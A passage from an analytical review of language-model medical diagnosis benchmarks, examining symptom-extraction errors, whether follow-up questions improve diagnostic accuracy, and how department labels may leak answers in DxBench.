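The other models also missed these symptoms more often than they falsely detected them. The only exception in the results table is GPT-4.1 Nano on cough, although the text lists the exception as Llama-3.1 8B. If extraction for a symptom record works the same way, models will miss symptoms more often than they invent them.

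When the models only had to decide whether an excerpt mentioned any symptom, the pattern changed, and five of the nine made more false detections than misses. Llama-3.1 8B found almost every excerpt with a symptom, but 31% of its detections were wrong. Since 68% of the excerpts mention a symptom, a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well.

The share of missed symptoms may also overstate how badly the models did. The human coders marked mentions of symptoms, probably including symptoms that the patient denied. The coders found rash in 198 excerpts and vomiting in 225, which is a lot for 264 interviews that mostly concern respiratory illness. Doctors often ask about such symptoms routinely, and most of these patients would say no. A model that looks for symptoms the patient has would leave out the denied ones, and the scoring would count each as a miss.

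The results fit this explanation. All nine models, from a small Llama to GPT-4.1, found between 61% and 68% of the excerpts about shortness of breath. Models this different probably wouldn't do almost equally badly unless they disagreed with the coders about what to count. They did better on cough, which patients with respiratory illness are more likely to have. However, Davis and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4.1's errors and found ambiguous mentions, such as a cold or bringing up sputum, that their simple instructions did not cover.

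The test's scoring does not check a symptom's status, so a model that finds every mention could record every denied symptom as present without losing points. The test also splits conversations into excerpts, which can separate a doctor's question from the patient's answer. GPT-4 did not have this difficulty when it extracted the DxBench symptoms, because it had the whole conversation.

The people who labeled these interviews agreed well on most symptoms, with an average kappa of 0.91. But kappa was only 0.68 for poor appetite and 0.55 for trouble drinking fluids, so some of the models' apparent errors on these symptoms may come from doubtful labels. The interviews were also spoken in English by people playing a part, whereas the patients behind DxBench typed their messages in Chinese.

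### Error rates in clinical notes and case reports

Most other measurements come from text that health professionals wrote. In *BRIDGE*, 68 of the 87 tasks use clinical notes or case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations. The table shows the best average score (out of 100) on each type of extraction task among 95 models tested without worked examples.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
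| Finding medical terms and their type | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Finding terms together with details such as timing or severity | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Converting text to standard codes or terms | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

A symptom record needs some version of all three tasks, and the scores suggest that finding a term is easier than recording the details that go with it. Five worked examples improved extraction substantially, but scores for standard codes stayed at around 15. GPT-4's task for DxBench was easier in that respect, because it could use any professional term instead of finding the right code in an official list. The averages combine many datasets in nine languages, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a model extracts symptoms from a Chinese consultation.

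Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, examined what happens to denied symptoms by running a diagnostic system on 750 published case reports of uncommon presentations. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, first rewrote each case as a list of symptoms the patient has and a list of symptoms the patient denies. Another program then matched each phrase to a standard term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms.

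Singh found 26 instances in which a denied symptom was counted as evidence of a symptom or disorder. Denied haemoptysis (coughing up blood) became haemoptysis. A denial of pain became "pain insensitivity", a disorder in which people cannot feel pain, and an unremarkable family history became hereditary fructose intolerance. The matching program looked for terms with a similar meaning, and "no pain" is close in wording to "pain insensitivity".

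We cannot calculate an error rate from these 26 errors because Singh does not report how many denied symptoms the system processed. If each came from a different report, they affected about 3.5% of the reports. The errors arose when the system matched phrases to standard terms, after the language model had labelled the symptoms as denied. A benchmark can therefore contain inverted symptoms even if the model read the text correctly. DxBench did not use this matching step, but other datasets that convert phrases to standard terms could have the same problem.

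In one of Singh's cases, the system made the opposite mistake and recorded denials that nobody had made. A 64-year-old woman had sarcoidosis, a disease that causes clusters of inflamed tissue in the lungs and other organs. The language model listed seven symptoms as absent, including cough, fever and weight loss, but the case report explicitly described only one of them as absent. The system also missed an enlarged spleen, because the report described abnormal uptake on a scan without using the standard term.

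One of the system's scores is

S = (V · A) / |A|

where V contains 1 for each symptom the patient has, −1 for each denied symptom and 0 for anything unrecorded. A describes the disease in the same way, and |A| is the number of symptoms in its profile. A denied symptom that the disease normally causes therefore lowers the score. Sarcoidosis initially scored −0.024, which put it last among the candidates. Removing the six false denials raised the score to 0.073, and adding the enlarged spleen raised it to 0.098. Sarcoidosis then ranked first. A researcher made these corrections for a single illustrative case, so they do not show how often false denials change a diagnosis.

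### Standard terms and patients' own words

Extraction errors matter less if a model reaches the same diagnosis from the record as from the original text. Wang and colleagues tested a limited version of this on Dxy. Their system gives several copies of a language model specialist knowledge about different diseases and combines their answers. It scored 86.1% with annotators' standard terms and 85.7% with the patients' original self-reports. The underlying model, Baichuan2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 72.4% with the standard terms and 72.6% with the self-reports on its own.

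The difference between 86.1% and 85.7% is less than half a patient on a test set of 104 cases, but a test this small could miss a real difference. If the system were right on only one of the two inputs for ten patients, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about six points. The comparison also covers only the opening message and uses standard terms that people extracted. It suggests that careful conversion to standard terms reduces accuracy only slightly on Dxy, but it does not test the effect of conversion mistakes or of symptoms lost from the rest of the conversation.

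Singh's results also suggest that a language model can still diagnose when symptom extraction is poor, if it also has the text. In a random sample of 500 reports, at least one of its five suggested diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis in 74.0% of cases with only one or two extracted symptoms, and in 75.0% of cases with ten or more. The model received a case summary along with the extracted symptoms, so it could use information that the extraction had missed. However, the matching was lenient, and only 6.6% of cases had a suggestion with exactly the same name as the reference diagnosis.

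*MENTALBENCH* (2026) found larger differences between professional and everyday language. Three language models wrote its synthetic cases from a psychiatrist-validated database of 23 mental disorders. Some cases are complete professional summaries, while others are first-person accounts in everyday language. The tested model chooses among four diagnoses for both types of case. The table shows selected results, with accuracy in per cent.

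| Model | Professional summaries | Patient narratives | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.7 | 64.9 | −15 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 90.8 | 75.5 | −15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9 | 84.1 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9 | 80.8 | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | −6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 80.0 | +5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0 | 88.5 | +17 |

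Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters scored an average of 10.6 points lower on the patient narratives than on the professional summaries, while larger models scored 3.7 points lower. *MENTALBENCH* attributes the difference to size, but the larger models' average includes GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which did better on the narratives. Without these two, the larger models' average drop was 6.8 points. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had unusually low scores on the summaries, so their improvement may have more to do with a problem on the summaries than with skill at interpreting everyday language.

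The narratives also contain less information, because the designers deliberately left out some of the evidence while trying to keep the minimum needed for the correct diagnosis. A model could lose accuracy because it misunderstood the patient or because the narrative omitted a useful fact. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the patient's message contained everything the standard terms were based on, and often included details, such as duration, that the terms left out. This difference is probably an important reason the two studies disagree.

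The type of disease may matter too. Dxy covers five common conditions, with symptoms such as a runny nose or watery stools that are easy to recognise in everyday words. Psychiatric diagnoses often depend on how long symptoms last and whether they occur together. To distinguish schizoaffective disorder from major depression with psychotic symptoms, for example, a doctor needs to know whether hallucinations or delusions continued for at least two weeks without a mood episode. A patient who says the voices "come and go" may not have given a usable answer. Models did particularly badly on narratives about ADHD and disorders related to schizophrenia.

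Model size is a less likely explanation. Baichuan2, which did equally well with both kinds of input on Dxy, is about as large as the models that lost the most on *MENTALBENCH*. A better comparison would describe the same patients in both standard terms and everyday language, with the same facts in each version. Adding known errors to some of the records, such as a missed symptom or a denied symptom recorded as present, would then show how much each kind of error lowers accuracy.

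## Do symptoms found by questioning improve the diagnosis?

Even if the answer is recorded accurately, asking a patient about an implicit symptom is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether implicit symptoms improve diagnosis on the same small benchmarks and reached conflicting results. In some tests the symptoms made no clear difference, and in others they raised accuracy by ten points or more.

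### Tests in which implicit symptoms added little

Wang and colleagues ran their 2024 multi-specialist system on the 142 test cases of MuZhi-4 with and without the implicit symptoms. The system received the symptoms that the original doctor had uncovered, rather than asking questions itself. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Symptoms received | Language model alone | Best single specialist | Combined specialists |
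|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 63.2 | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| Explicit and implicit | 63.1 | 66.9 | 75.2 |
| Explicit and implicit, without denied symptoms | 63.8 | 64.7 | 76.0 |

With the full record, the combined system diagnosed about three fewer children correctly. A paired t-test gave p = 0.244, so the loss could easily be due to chance. If the test compared the answers child by child, this p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of almost 6 points to a gain of about 1.5, so a large benefit for this system is unlikely.

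Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between the diseases. Of the symptoms in MuZhi-4, 59.1% occur in all four diseases, 25.8% in three, 10.6% in two and 4.5% in one. They give the example of cough, which affects 95.8% of the children with bronchitis but also affects 53.1% of those with an upper respiratory infection.

However, a symptom that occurs in several diseases can still be strong evidence if its frequency differs. Suppose that a child has one of these two illnesses and both are equally likely. A confirmed cough raises the probability of bronchitis from 50% to 64%. A denied cough lowers it to

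0.042 / (0.042 + 0.469) = 8%

The language model may have had trouble using such differences because it had not trained on MuZhi cases and had no information on how common each symptom was among them. The 2018 classifier, which had trained on the records, gained 12 points from the implicit symptoms, so the records contained useful information that the multi-specialist system did not use.

GPT-4 also gained little from questioning in the interactive test by Chen and colleagues, who built DxBench, but it asked very few questions. It could ask up to five per case but averaged 0.4 on MuZhi and 0.6 on Dxy, so at least 60% of the MuZhi patients got no question. Compared with diagnosing from the explicit symptoms alone, its accuracy fell by 1.5 points on MuZhi (two fewer correct diagnoses) and rose by 2.9 points on Dxy (three more).

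Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to name a disease if it judged a diagnosis possible, and otherwise to ask about one symptom. They also tried a prompt that required written reasoning and a multiple-choice version with "unsure" as an option, but neither raised the average above 0.7 questions. These results show that GPT-4 rarely asked questions, but they provide little evidence of how useful the answers would have been.

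### Tests in which they helped

Other models asked more questions in the same experiment. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average number of questions in brackets.

| Model | MuZhi | Dxy | DxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1.5 (0.4) | +2.9 (0.6) | +2.4 (0.6) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −6.3 (1.9) | +8.7 (1.7) | −0.9 (1.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1.4 (1.8) | +10.6 (1.8) | +2.7 (1.8) |
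| DiagnosisGPT | +3.5 (2.4) | +14.9 (2.8) | +7.6 (3.1) |

Claude's gain on Dxy amounts to 11 more patients diagnosed correctly. DiagnosisGPT's gain of 7.6 points on DxBench amounts to about 87 more, the most convincing result in the table. DiagnosisGPT's figures are for a confidence threshold of 0.6, the strictest setting in the main comparison. Raising the threshold to 0.7 on DxBench increased the average number of questions to 4.2 but improved accuracy by less than one further point. When DiagnosisGPT had to choose from 9,604 diseases instead of three, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 44.2% after about three questions.

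Some of these gains may come from the simulated patient, which knew the diagnosis and could have confirmed symptoms that the real patient never reported.

All four models gained most on Dxy, although its cases have the fewest implicit symptoms. An experiment by Chen and colleagues, who developed DxFormer, helps to explain this. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, once on explicit symptoms only and once on all symptoms. The difference between the two accuracies is roughly how much a questioning system could gain. They also gave the same type of classifier the symptoms that DxFormer had found with at most ten questions.

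| | Dxy | MuZhi-4 (1,733 cases) | MuZhi-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from explicit symptoms | 64.4% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy with the symptoms DxFormer found | 78.9% | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy from all symptoms | 85.6% | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| Implicit symptoms per case | 1.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Share of them that DxFormer found | 51% | 48% | 45% |

Adding all the implicit symptoms gains 21 points on Dxy, 11 on MuZhi-4 and 21 on MuZhi-10. That is about 12 points per symptom on Dxy, but only 2 or 3 on MuZhi-4 and MuZhi-10. DxFormer found about half of the implicit symptoms, which gave it between half and two-thirds of the possible gain.

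The accuracy from all symptoms is not a strict upper bound, since a better classifier can exceed it. DxFormer's own classifier reached about 78% on MuZhi-4 with a limit of more than 20 questions. The all-symptom accuracy may also overstate what symptoms contribute, because a trained classifier can learn from the doctor's choice of questions. On MuZhi-10, the denied symptoms alone added 11.7 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from the confirmed ones. Part of that gain may come from this effect, since each denied symptom hints at what the doctor suspected.

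*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper, measures the value of questions separately from diagnostic skill. Various models interviewed simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 made every diagnosis. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases from the opening complaint, 69.2% after GPT-4o's questions and 85.2% from the complete patient profile. GPT-4o's interviews covered only 37% of the relevant information but provided 64% of the accuracy gain that the complete profile did. The patients came from exam questions, published cases and synthetic records, so the gain may be a different size in online consultations. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 also did better after asking questions than from the first message alone.

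### How Chain of Diagnosis chooses a question

DiagnosisGPT asks more than GPT-4 because its method, Chain of Diagnosis, makes it continue until it is sufficiently confident. Chen and colleagues trained it on synthetic cases to follow five steps:

1. Summarise the patient's message as a list of symptoms.
2. Take the candidate diseases from the benchmark or, in open-ended diagnosis, retrieve a few likely ones from a database.
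3. Write out how well each disease fits the symptoms.
4. Give each disease a confidence between 0 and 1, with all the confidences adding up to 1.
5. If the highest confidence exceeds a threshold τ, name that disease. Otherwise, ask about one symptom and return to the first step.

The question should reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the confidences, H(C), much as the outpatient referral benchmark did for departments, and choose the symptom s with the largest reduction, H(C) − H(C|s). They applied this rule when they built the training conversations, where the candidates were the implicit symptoms in the case and one more that GPT-4 suggested. DiagnosisGPT then learned to write similar questions from these conversations.

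The rule has a weakness, because H(C|s) is the entropy after adding s to the patient's symptoms, as if the answer were certain to be "yes". A patient can also say no, so a complete calculation would use the average

P(yes) · H(C|yes) + P(no) · H(C|no)

Without this average, a question about a rare symptom that points to one disease can look excellent, even if almost every patient would answer no.

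In the paper's example of the user with an abdominal lump, the confidences changed as follows after the user confirmed blood in the stool.

| Disease | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Cyst of the greater omentum (a fatty fold in the abdomen) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Intestinal tumour | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recurrent tumour behind the abdominal lining | 0.45 | 0.25 |

DiagnosisGPT's highest confidence in any diagnosis was initially 0.45, below the threshold, so it asked a question. The answer changed the leading diagnosis to an intestinal tumour, with a confidence of 0.60, and DiagnosisGPT gave that diagnosis. Entropy fell only from 1.46 to 1.35 bits. If the answer had instead raised confidence in the original leading diagnosis to 0.70 and left the other two at 0.15 each, entropy would have fallen to 1.18 bits, but the diagnosis would not have changed. The question that reduces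 entropy most is therefore not always the one that improves accuracy most.

The example is less convincing as an explanation of the model's decision. DiagnosisGPT's reasoning includes rectal bleeding before the user mentions it. It also ranks the intestinal tumour as more likely than the recurrent tumour, but the confidences below it are in the opposite order. After the user confirms the bleeding, the confidences change but the reasoning stays word for word the same, so a doctor reading it could not tell why they changed.

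The confidence threshold itself seems to help. Chen and colleagues retrained the model without it, so that the model decided directly whether to ask a question. On DxBench, this version asked 0.8 questions per case and reached 59.2% accuracy, while DiagnosisGPT with a threshold of 0.5 asked 1.8 questions and reached 62.4%. The paper also reports accuracy above 90% at a threshold of 0.55, but that figure comes from full records and excludes every case in which confidence stayed below the threshold.

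### Finding more symptoms without diagnosing much better

Symptom recall and diagnostic accuracy often rise together, but by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2022 with BR-Agent, which estimates the probability of each disease from the known symptoms and combines two rules to choose a question. One rule favours symptoms common in the suspected disease, to confirm it, and the other favours symptoms that distinguish it from the alternatives.

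In one example with BR-Agent, the suspected diagnoses are hand-foot-and-mouth disease and an upper respiratory infection. Fever is common in both, so asking about it would barely help to distinguish them. Herpes is less common overall but typical of hand-foot-and-mouth disease. BR-Agent's next question is therefore about herpes, and when the patient confirms it, the probability of hand-foot-and-mouth disease rises to 96%.

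Liu and colleagues also ran the system with a general neural network in place of the two rules. Both versions use the same method to infer the disease, so they differ mainly in their questions. GMD-12 is the team's own dataset of 2,374 hospital records covering 12 diseases.

| Benchmark | Recall without the rules | Recall with the rules | Accuracy without the rules | Accuracy with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
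| Dxy | 28% | 49% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| GMD-12 | 17% | 50% | 74% | 82% |
| MuZhi | 29% | 67% | 73% | 76% |

MuZhi had the largest increase in recall and the smallest increase in accuracy. The contrast is even sharper when BR-Agent is compared with KR-DS, an earlier system. BR-Agent raised recall on MuZhi from 13% to 67% but accuracy only from 73% to 76%. Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose so little because the MuZhi diseases are too similar, but their example is bronchitis and infantile diarrhoea, which should be among the easiest to tell apart. Bronchitis and upper respiratory infection would be a better example.

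In the DxFormer experiments, a reimplementation of the 2018 MuZhi agent asked nearly ten questions per patient on MuZhi-10 but found only 4.7% of the implicit symptoms. It diagnosed 40.8% of cases correctly, while the support vector machine diagnosed 50.1% correctly without asking any questions.

*DocCHA* reports the opposite pattern, with a larger gain in accuracy than in recall. Its system checks for missing symptoms, then missing medical history, then weak links in its reasoning, and asks further questions when a check scores too low. On 100 IMCS-21 consultations, its accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 90.7% for GPT-4o with ordinary instructions. Recall, the share of relevant information found, rose only from 52.1% to 54.5%. The abstract claims an improvement of over 30% in symptom recall, but no comparison in the results table comes close to that.

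The gain in accuracy amounts to about five more patients diagnosed correctly, and the experiment had no version without questions, so it cannot show how much the questions contributed. The scores are also surprisingly high. Even GPT-3.5 reached 87.7%, while DxFormer got 63.3% on the larger test set from the same source. The scores may be this high because the simulated patient answered from the complete transcript, which can include the doctor's diagnosis.

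Asking about more subjects may even distract from the diagnosis. In experiments by Seo and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 models collected more of the information in the clinical guidelines when they interviewed in Korean, but diagnoses were more accurate after interviews in English. A reading of the conversations suggested that the English interviews pursued a single symptom in detail, while the Korean ones covered many symptoms and brought in more possible diseases. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered slightly more of the relevant information than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 diagnosed fewer cases correctly from Claude's interviews (66.2%) than from GPT-4o's (69.2%).

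After the interview, the model still has to weigh the answers. Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, measured this step separately. They combined small language models with a Bayesian network, a table of probabilities linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms. For each disease D, the network calculates

P(D | answers) ∝ P(D | risk factors) × Π P(confirmed symptom | D) × Π P(denied symptom | D)

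where each product covers all the symptoms of that kind. The small models first used these probabilities only to choose questions, and then also to make the diagnosis. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right, in per cent. DDXPlus consists of synthetic patients, while the second dataset comes from the hospital notes of 197 real patients with lung-related illnesses.

| Model and dataset | Without the network | Network guides the questions | Network also guides the diagnosis |
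|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, DDXPlus | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| Qwen3 4B, hospital notes | 36 | 37 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B, DDXPlus | 37 | 38 | 48 |
| Qwen3 8B, hospital notes | 38 | 43 | 49 |

Better questions added between 1 and 5 points, and help with interpreting the answers added another 5 to 10. The small models evidently received useful answers but did not make good use of them. The network made little difference to large models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy changed from 70% to 67% on DDXPlus and from 63% to 64% on the hospital notes. Saley and colleagues suggest that large models already do much of this reasoning themselves.

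### Can models use evidence that arrives late?

Large models had more trouble in a study of emergency triage. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed six models progressively more of a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models did not ask the questions themselves. At each of five points, they rated the patient's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

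The team first tested the models after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining conversation. Programs generated 425 conversations from real emergency records, and two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The team also tested the models on the complete records behind the 425 generated conversations.

Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the correct level using quadratic weighted kappa. Unlike ordinary kappa, it penalises each error by the square of the number of levels it is off, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2.

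The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete records. All of them scored lower at every point in the conversations. More conversation did not help, and the later judgements of Claude Opus 4.6 and the larger Qwen model were worse than their first. Longer reasoning, a prompt with a step-by-step plan and a majority vote over five answers did not solve the problem, though the two smallest models improved slightly with one of these methods.

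Srirag and colleagues removed or moved some of the turns to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Removing the first four turns changed agreement by between 0.02 and 0.21 at the first point, and the effect lasted to the end. Removing later turns made almost no difference. They conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models are "anchoring" in the usual sense of relying too much on whatever comes first. When the team moved the four opening turns to the end, each model's final score returned to its normal level, so the models seem to depend on the content of the complaint wherever it appears. But shuffling the turns also changed the scores, so order probably has some effect.

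In a further experiment on 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could decide at each point whether to give a level or wait for more. The clinicians usually waited longer.

| | Agreement from complete records (425 cases) | Agreement when free to wait (50 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.295 |
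| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.280 |
| Three clinicians | – | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |

The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to judge urgency, but the best model reached only 0.295. The models also did poorly when they judged the complete conversation, so stopping too early cannot be the whole explanation.

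The models could find relevant facts in the later turns. When Srirag and colleagues removed the opening, the models could still roughly infer the main complaint. Claude and GPT-5.5 also agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns of the most urgent generated cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent.

The team then measured the surprisal of the correct level, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that level. For the four models whose probabilities were available, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 from the first point to the last, equivalent to the probability of the correct level falling to between about 48% and 16% of its earlier value. Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that the models extracted the facts but failed to combine them. It could also mean that the models became more certain of answers that were already wrong, which would raise surprisal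 even if few judgements changed.

These results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis, because urgency depends on vital signs and on how many hospital resources a patient will need. Two patients with the same disease can belong at different triage levels. The main complaint also has a special role in the triage rules because it helps settle the first two decisions. A later answer about a rash might identify the disease without changing the urgency. Further answers clearly helped GPT-5 in Gong and colleagues' diagnostic test. The triage study still shows why the number of symptoms a model has collected is a poor measure of what it has understood.

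### When an extra symptom is useful

An answer can improve accuracy only if it could change the leading diagnosis. If a model uses the correct probabilities, its expected accuracy after a question is

Σ max P(disease) · P(answer | disease)

where the sum covers the possible answers and the maximum is over the diseases. Suppose that hand-foot-and-mouth disease and an upper respiratory infection are equally likely, and that 80% of patients with either illness have a fever. Asking about fever leaves the expected accuracy at 50%. If 70% of patients with the first illness have herpes sores but only 2% of those with the second, asking about the sores raises it to 0.35 + 0.49 = 84%. The figures are invented, but they show how one well-chosen question on Dxy could be worth more than several on MuZhi.

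Even a symptom that is more common in one disease than another may not improve accuracy if the first guess is already strong. Suppose disease A has a probability of 80% and disease B 20%, and a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with A and 30% of those with B. A "yes" raises the probability of A to 89% and a "no" lowers it to 70%. The model names A in both cases, so its expected accuracy stays at 80%. The answer might still be useful to a doctor, because a 30% chance of B could justify a test, but a benchmark that scores only the named disease doesn't measure that benefit.

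By the same formula, a truthful answer can never lower the expected accuracy of a model that weighs evidence correctly, because the model would change its diagnosis only when the answer gave it reason to. Mixtral diagnosed nine fewer MuZhi patients correctly after asking questions, which must have been due to chance, false answers from the simulated patient or poor use of true ones. An extra symptom is therefore most useful to a model that has learned how often the symptom occurs in each disease and what it means when a patient denies having it.

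A symptom's value also depends on what other information the model has. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one type of information at a time from exam questions and published cases, and measured the drop in Llama 3.3 70B's diagnostic accuracy. Removing the symptoms lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 16.6 for imaging results and 19.8 for laboratory tests. In these cases the remaining text often made up for the missing symptoms. Someone writing to an online clinic usually has no scan or blood test results, so a symptom may matter more there.

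Finally, the patient has to be able to answer the question. Weight loss could be a reason to look for something more serious than reflux, but the man with the burning chest doesn't own a scale. Asking whether his clothes have become looser might get a more useful reply.

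## Does knowing the department help the diagnosis or give it away?

*MedMASLab* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for testing teams of language models, includes a sample question from DxBench. The patient has vomiting, abdominal pain and yellow sputum. According to the prompt, he "should go to the Surgery department". The model must choose between cholangitis (an infection of the bile ducts), indigestion and acute enteritis (an inflamed intestine).

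Vomiting and abdominal pain fit all three diseases, and yellow sputum, which suggests a chest infection, fits none. But surgeons often treat cholangitis, because a blocked bile duct may need draining, and rarely treat indigestion or enteritis. A model could therefore pick cholangitis from the department alone. Qian and colleagues do not give the correct answer, but it is probably cholangitis.

### Where the department comes from

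The department is a fair hint only if someone could have known it before the diagnosis. DxBench's department labels follow from the reference diagnosis, so if "Surgery" is one of them, as seems likely, it gives away information about the answer. But "Surgery" could also be the specialty the patient consulted on haodf.com, which would be legitimate evidence. Chen and colleagues, who built DxBench, included only symptoms and candidate diseases in their own test prompt, so their scores don't have this problem.

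*OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark of hospital meetings about cancer patients, removes any statement that nobody could have known when the doctors made their decision, even if it does not mention the answer. This rule would keep a triage nurse's choice of department but remove a department looked up from the final diagnosis. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a narrower check, in which a language model looks for phrases that directly state the confirmed diagnosis. That check would miss the looked-up department, because a name like "Surgery" does not state a diagnosis.

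A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters where the department label comes from. It assumes that the three diseases are equally likely given the symptoms. The middle columns give, for each disease, the share of patients with that disease and these symptoms who are labelled "Surgery".

| Who chose the department | Cholangitis | Indigestion | Enteritis | Probability of cholangitis, given "Surgery" |
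|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knew the diagnosis | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A nurse who saw the patient | 40% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| A nurse who knew only the listed symptoms | 20% | 20% | 20% | 33% |

A nurse who sees the patient may notice yellow skin or a rigid abdomen, so the nurse's choice of department can add evidence that the symptom record lacks. If the nurse knows only the listed symptoms, the choice adds no new evidence. It could still help a model that interprets the symptoms badly, but not one that uses them perfectly.

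Even a leaked label is useless when all three candidate diseases belong to the same department. This may happen often in DxBench, because Chen and colleagues' search program picked wrong options that resembled the case. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares of questions in which one, two or three of the options belong to the named department, a program that ignored the symptoms and guessed within the department would have an accuracy of

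f₁ + f₂/2 + f₃/3

If the shares were 30%, 40% and 30%, the result would be 60%, about what GPT-4 scored from the explicit symptoms without any department. The real shares are unknown, but the dataset is public, so anyone could count them. Until someone does, it is hard to say how much of a score on the MedMASLab version, such as a small Qwen model's 63%, reflects medical reasoning.

### Systems that choose a disease group themselves

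A system that works out the department from the patient's symptoms cannot benefit from a leaked label. In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020) modelled such a system on a hospital. They divided the diseases into groups and trained one "worker" model per group to ask about the symptoms of its diseases. A "master" model chooses which worker questions the patient. The worker returns control when the patient confirms a symptom or it reaches its limit of five questions. The master can then choose another worker or use a separate classifier to name a disease.

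The classifier chooses from all the diseases, so it can still reach the right diagnosis if the master picks the wrong disease group first. In one example, a simulated patient with cerebral oedema (swelling of the brain) reports a headache. The master first picks the worker for mental disorders, which asks about neck pain, general aches and vomiting, and the patient confirms the vomiting. The master then switches to the worker for the nervous system, which finds a loss of sensation, and the classifier gives the right diagnosis. In the earlier system by Kao and colleagues, the workers make the diagnosis themselves. That system asked the same patient about nine symptoms, found one, and diagnosed encephalitis.

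Several papers compare this design with the "flat" 2018 system, which chooses from one long list of symptoms and diseases. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Who reports the figures | Benchmark | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MuZhi-4 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Dxy | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| Liao and colleagues | MuZhi-4 (1,490 cases) | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Chen and colleagues (DxBench) | MuZhi-4 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
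| Chen and colleagues (DxBench) | Dxy | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* | MuZhi-4 (1,733 cases) | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* | Dxy | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* | MuZhi-10 | 40.8 | 55.6 |

The difference in the first comparison, 69.4% against 69.0%, is less than one patient in a test set of 142. There was little room for improvement because Liao and colleagues put each of the four diseases in its own group, so choosing a worker amounts to choosing which disease to ask about.

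Routing explains only a small part of the gain of almost 15 points on MuZhi-10. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Disease Diagnosis*, the later journal paper on this design, also tested a version that kept the separate classifier but removed the master and the groups. That version scored 54.0%, so the groups added only 1.6 points, or about 13 patients if the test set was the usual 811 cases. The groups had a larger effect on the questions, raising symptom recall from 11% to 30%. On MuZhi-4 and Dxy, removing the groups lowered accuracy by between four and five points.

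The flat system is also a weak baseline on MuZhi-10. It did worse there than the simple classifier Chen and colleagues used in the DxFormer experiments, even though that classifier asked no questions. The journal paper's own classifier reached 53.2% from explicit symptoms alone, only 2.4 points below the full hierarchical system.

Routing may help more when there are more diseases to choose from. On synthetic SymCat patients, whose diagnoses cover 90 diseases in nine groups, the hierarchical system scored 50.4%, compared with 45.2% for Kao and colleagues' design and 34.3% for the flat system. It also asked far more questions, averaging 13.0 turns to the flat system's 2.5. Most of the hierarchical system's wrong diagnoses were in the right group, so telling it the correct group would have prevented only a minority of its mistakes.

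None of this directly tests hospital departments. The SymCat groups follow the chapters of an international classification of diseases, while the MuZhi-10 groups consist of diseases with similar symptoms. Grouping by similarity keeps easily confused diseases together, but hospital departments may separate them. For example, cholangitis and enteritis can both begin with abdominal pain and vomiting, yet different departments may treat them.

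### What specialist knowledge adds

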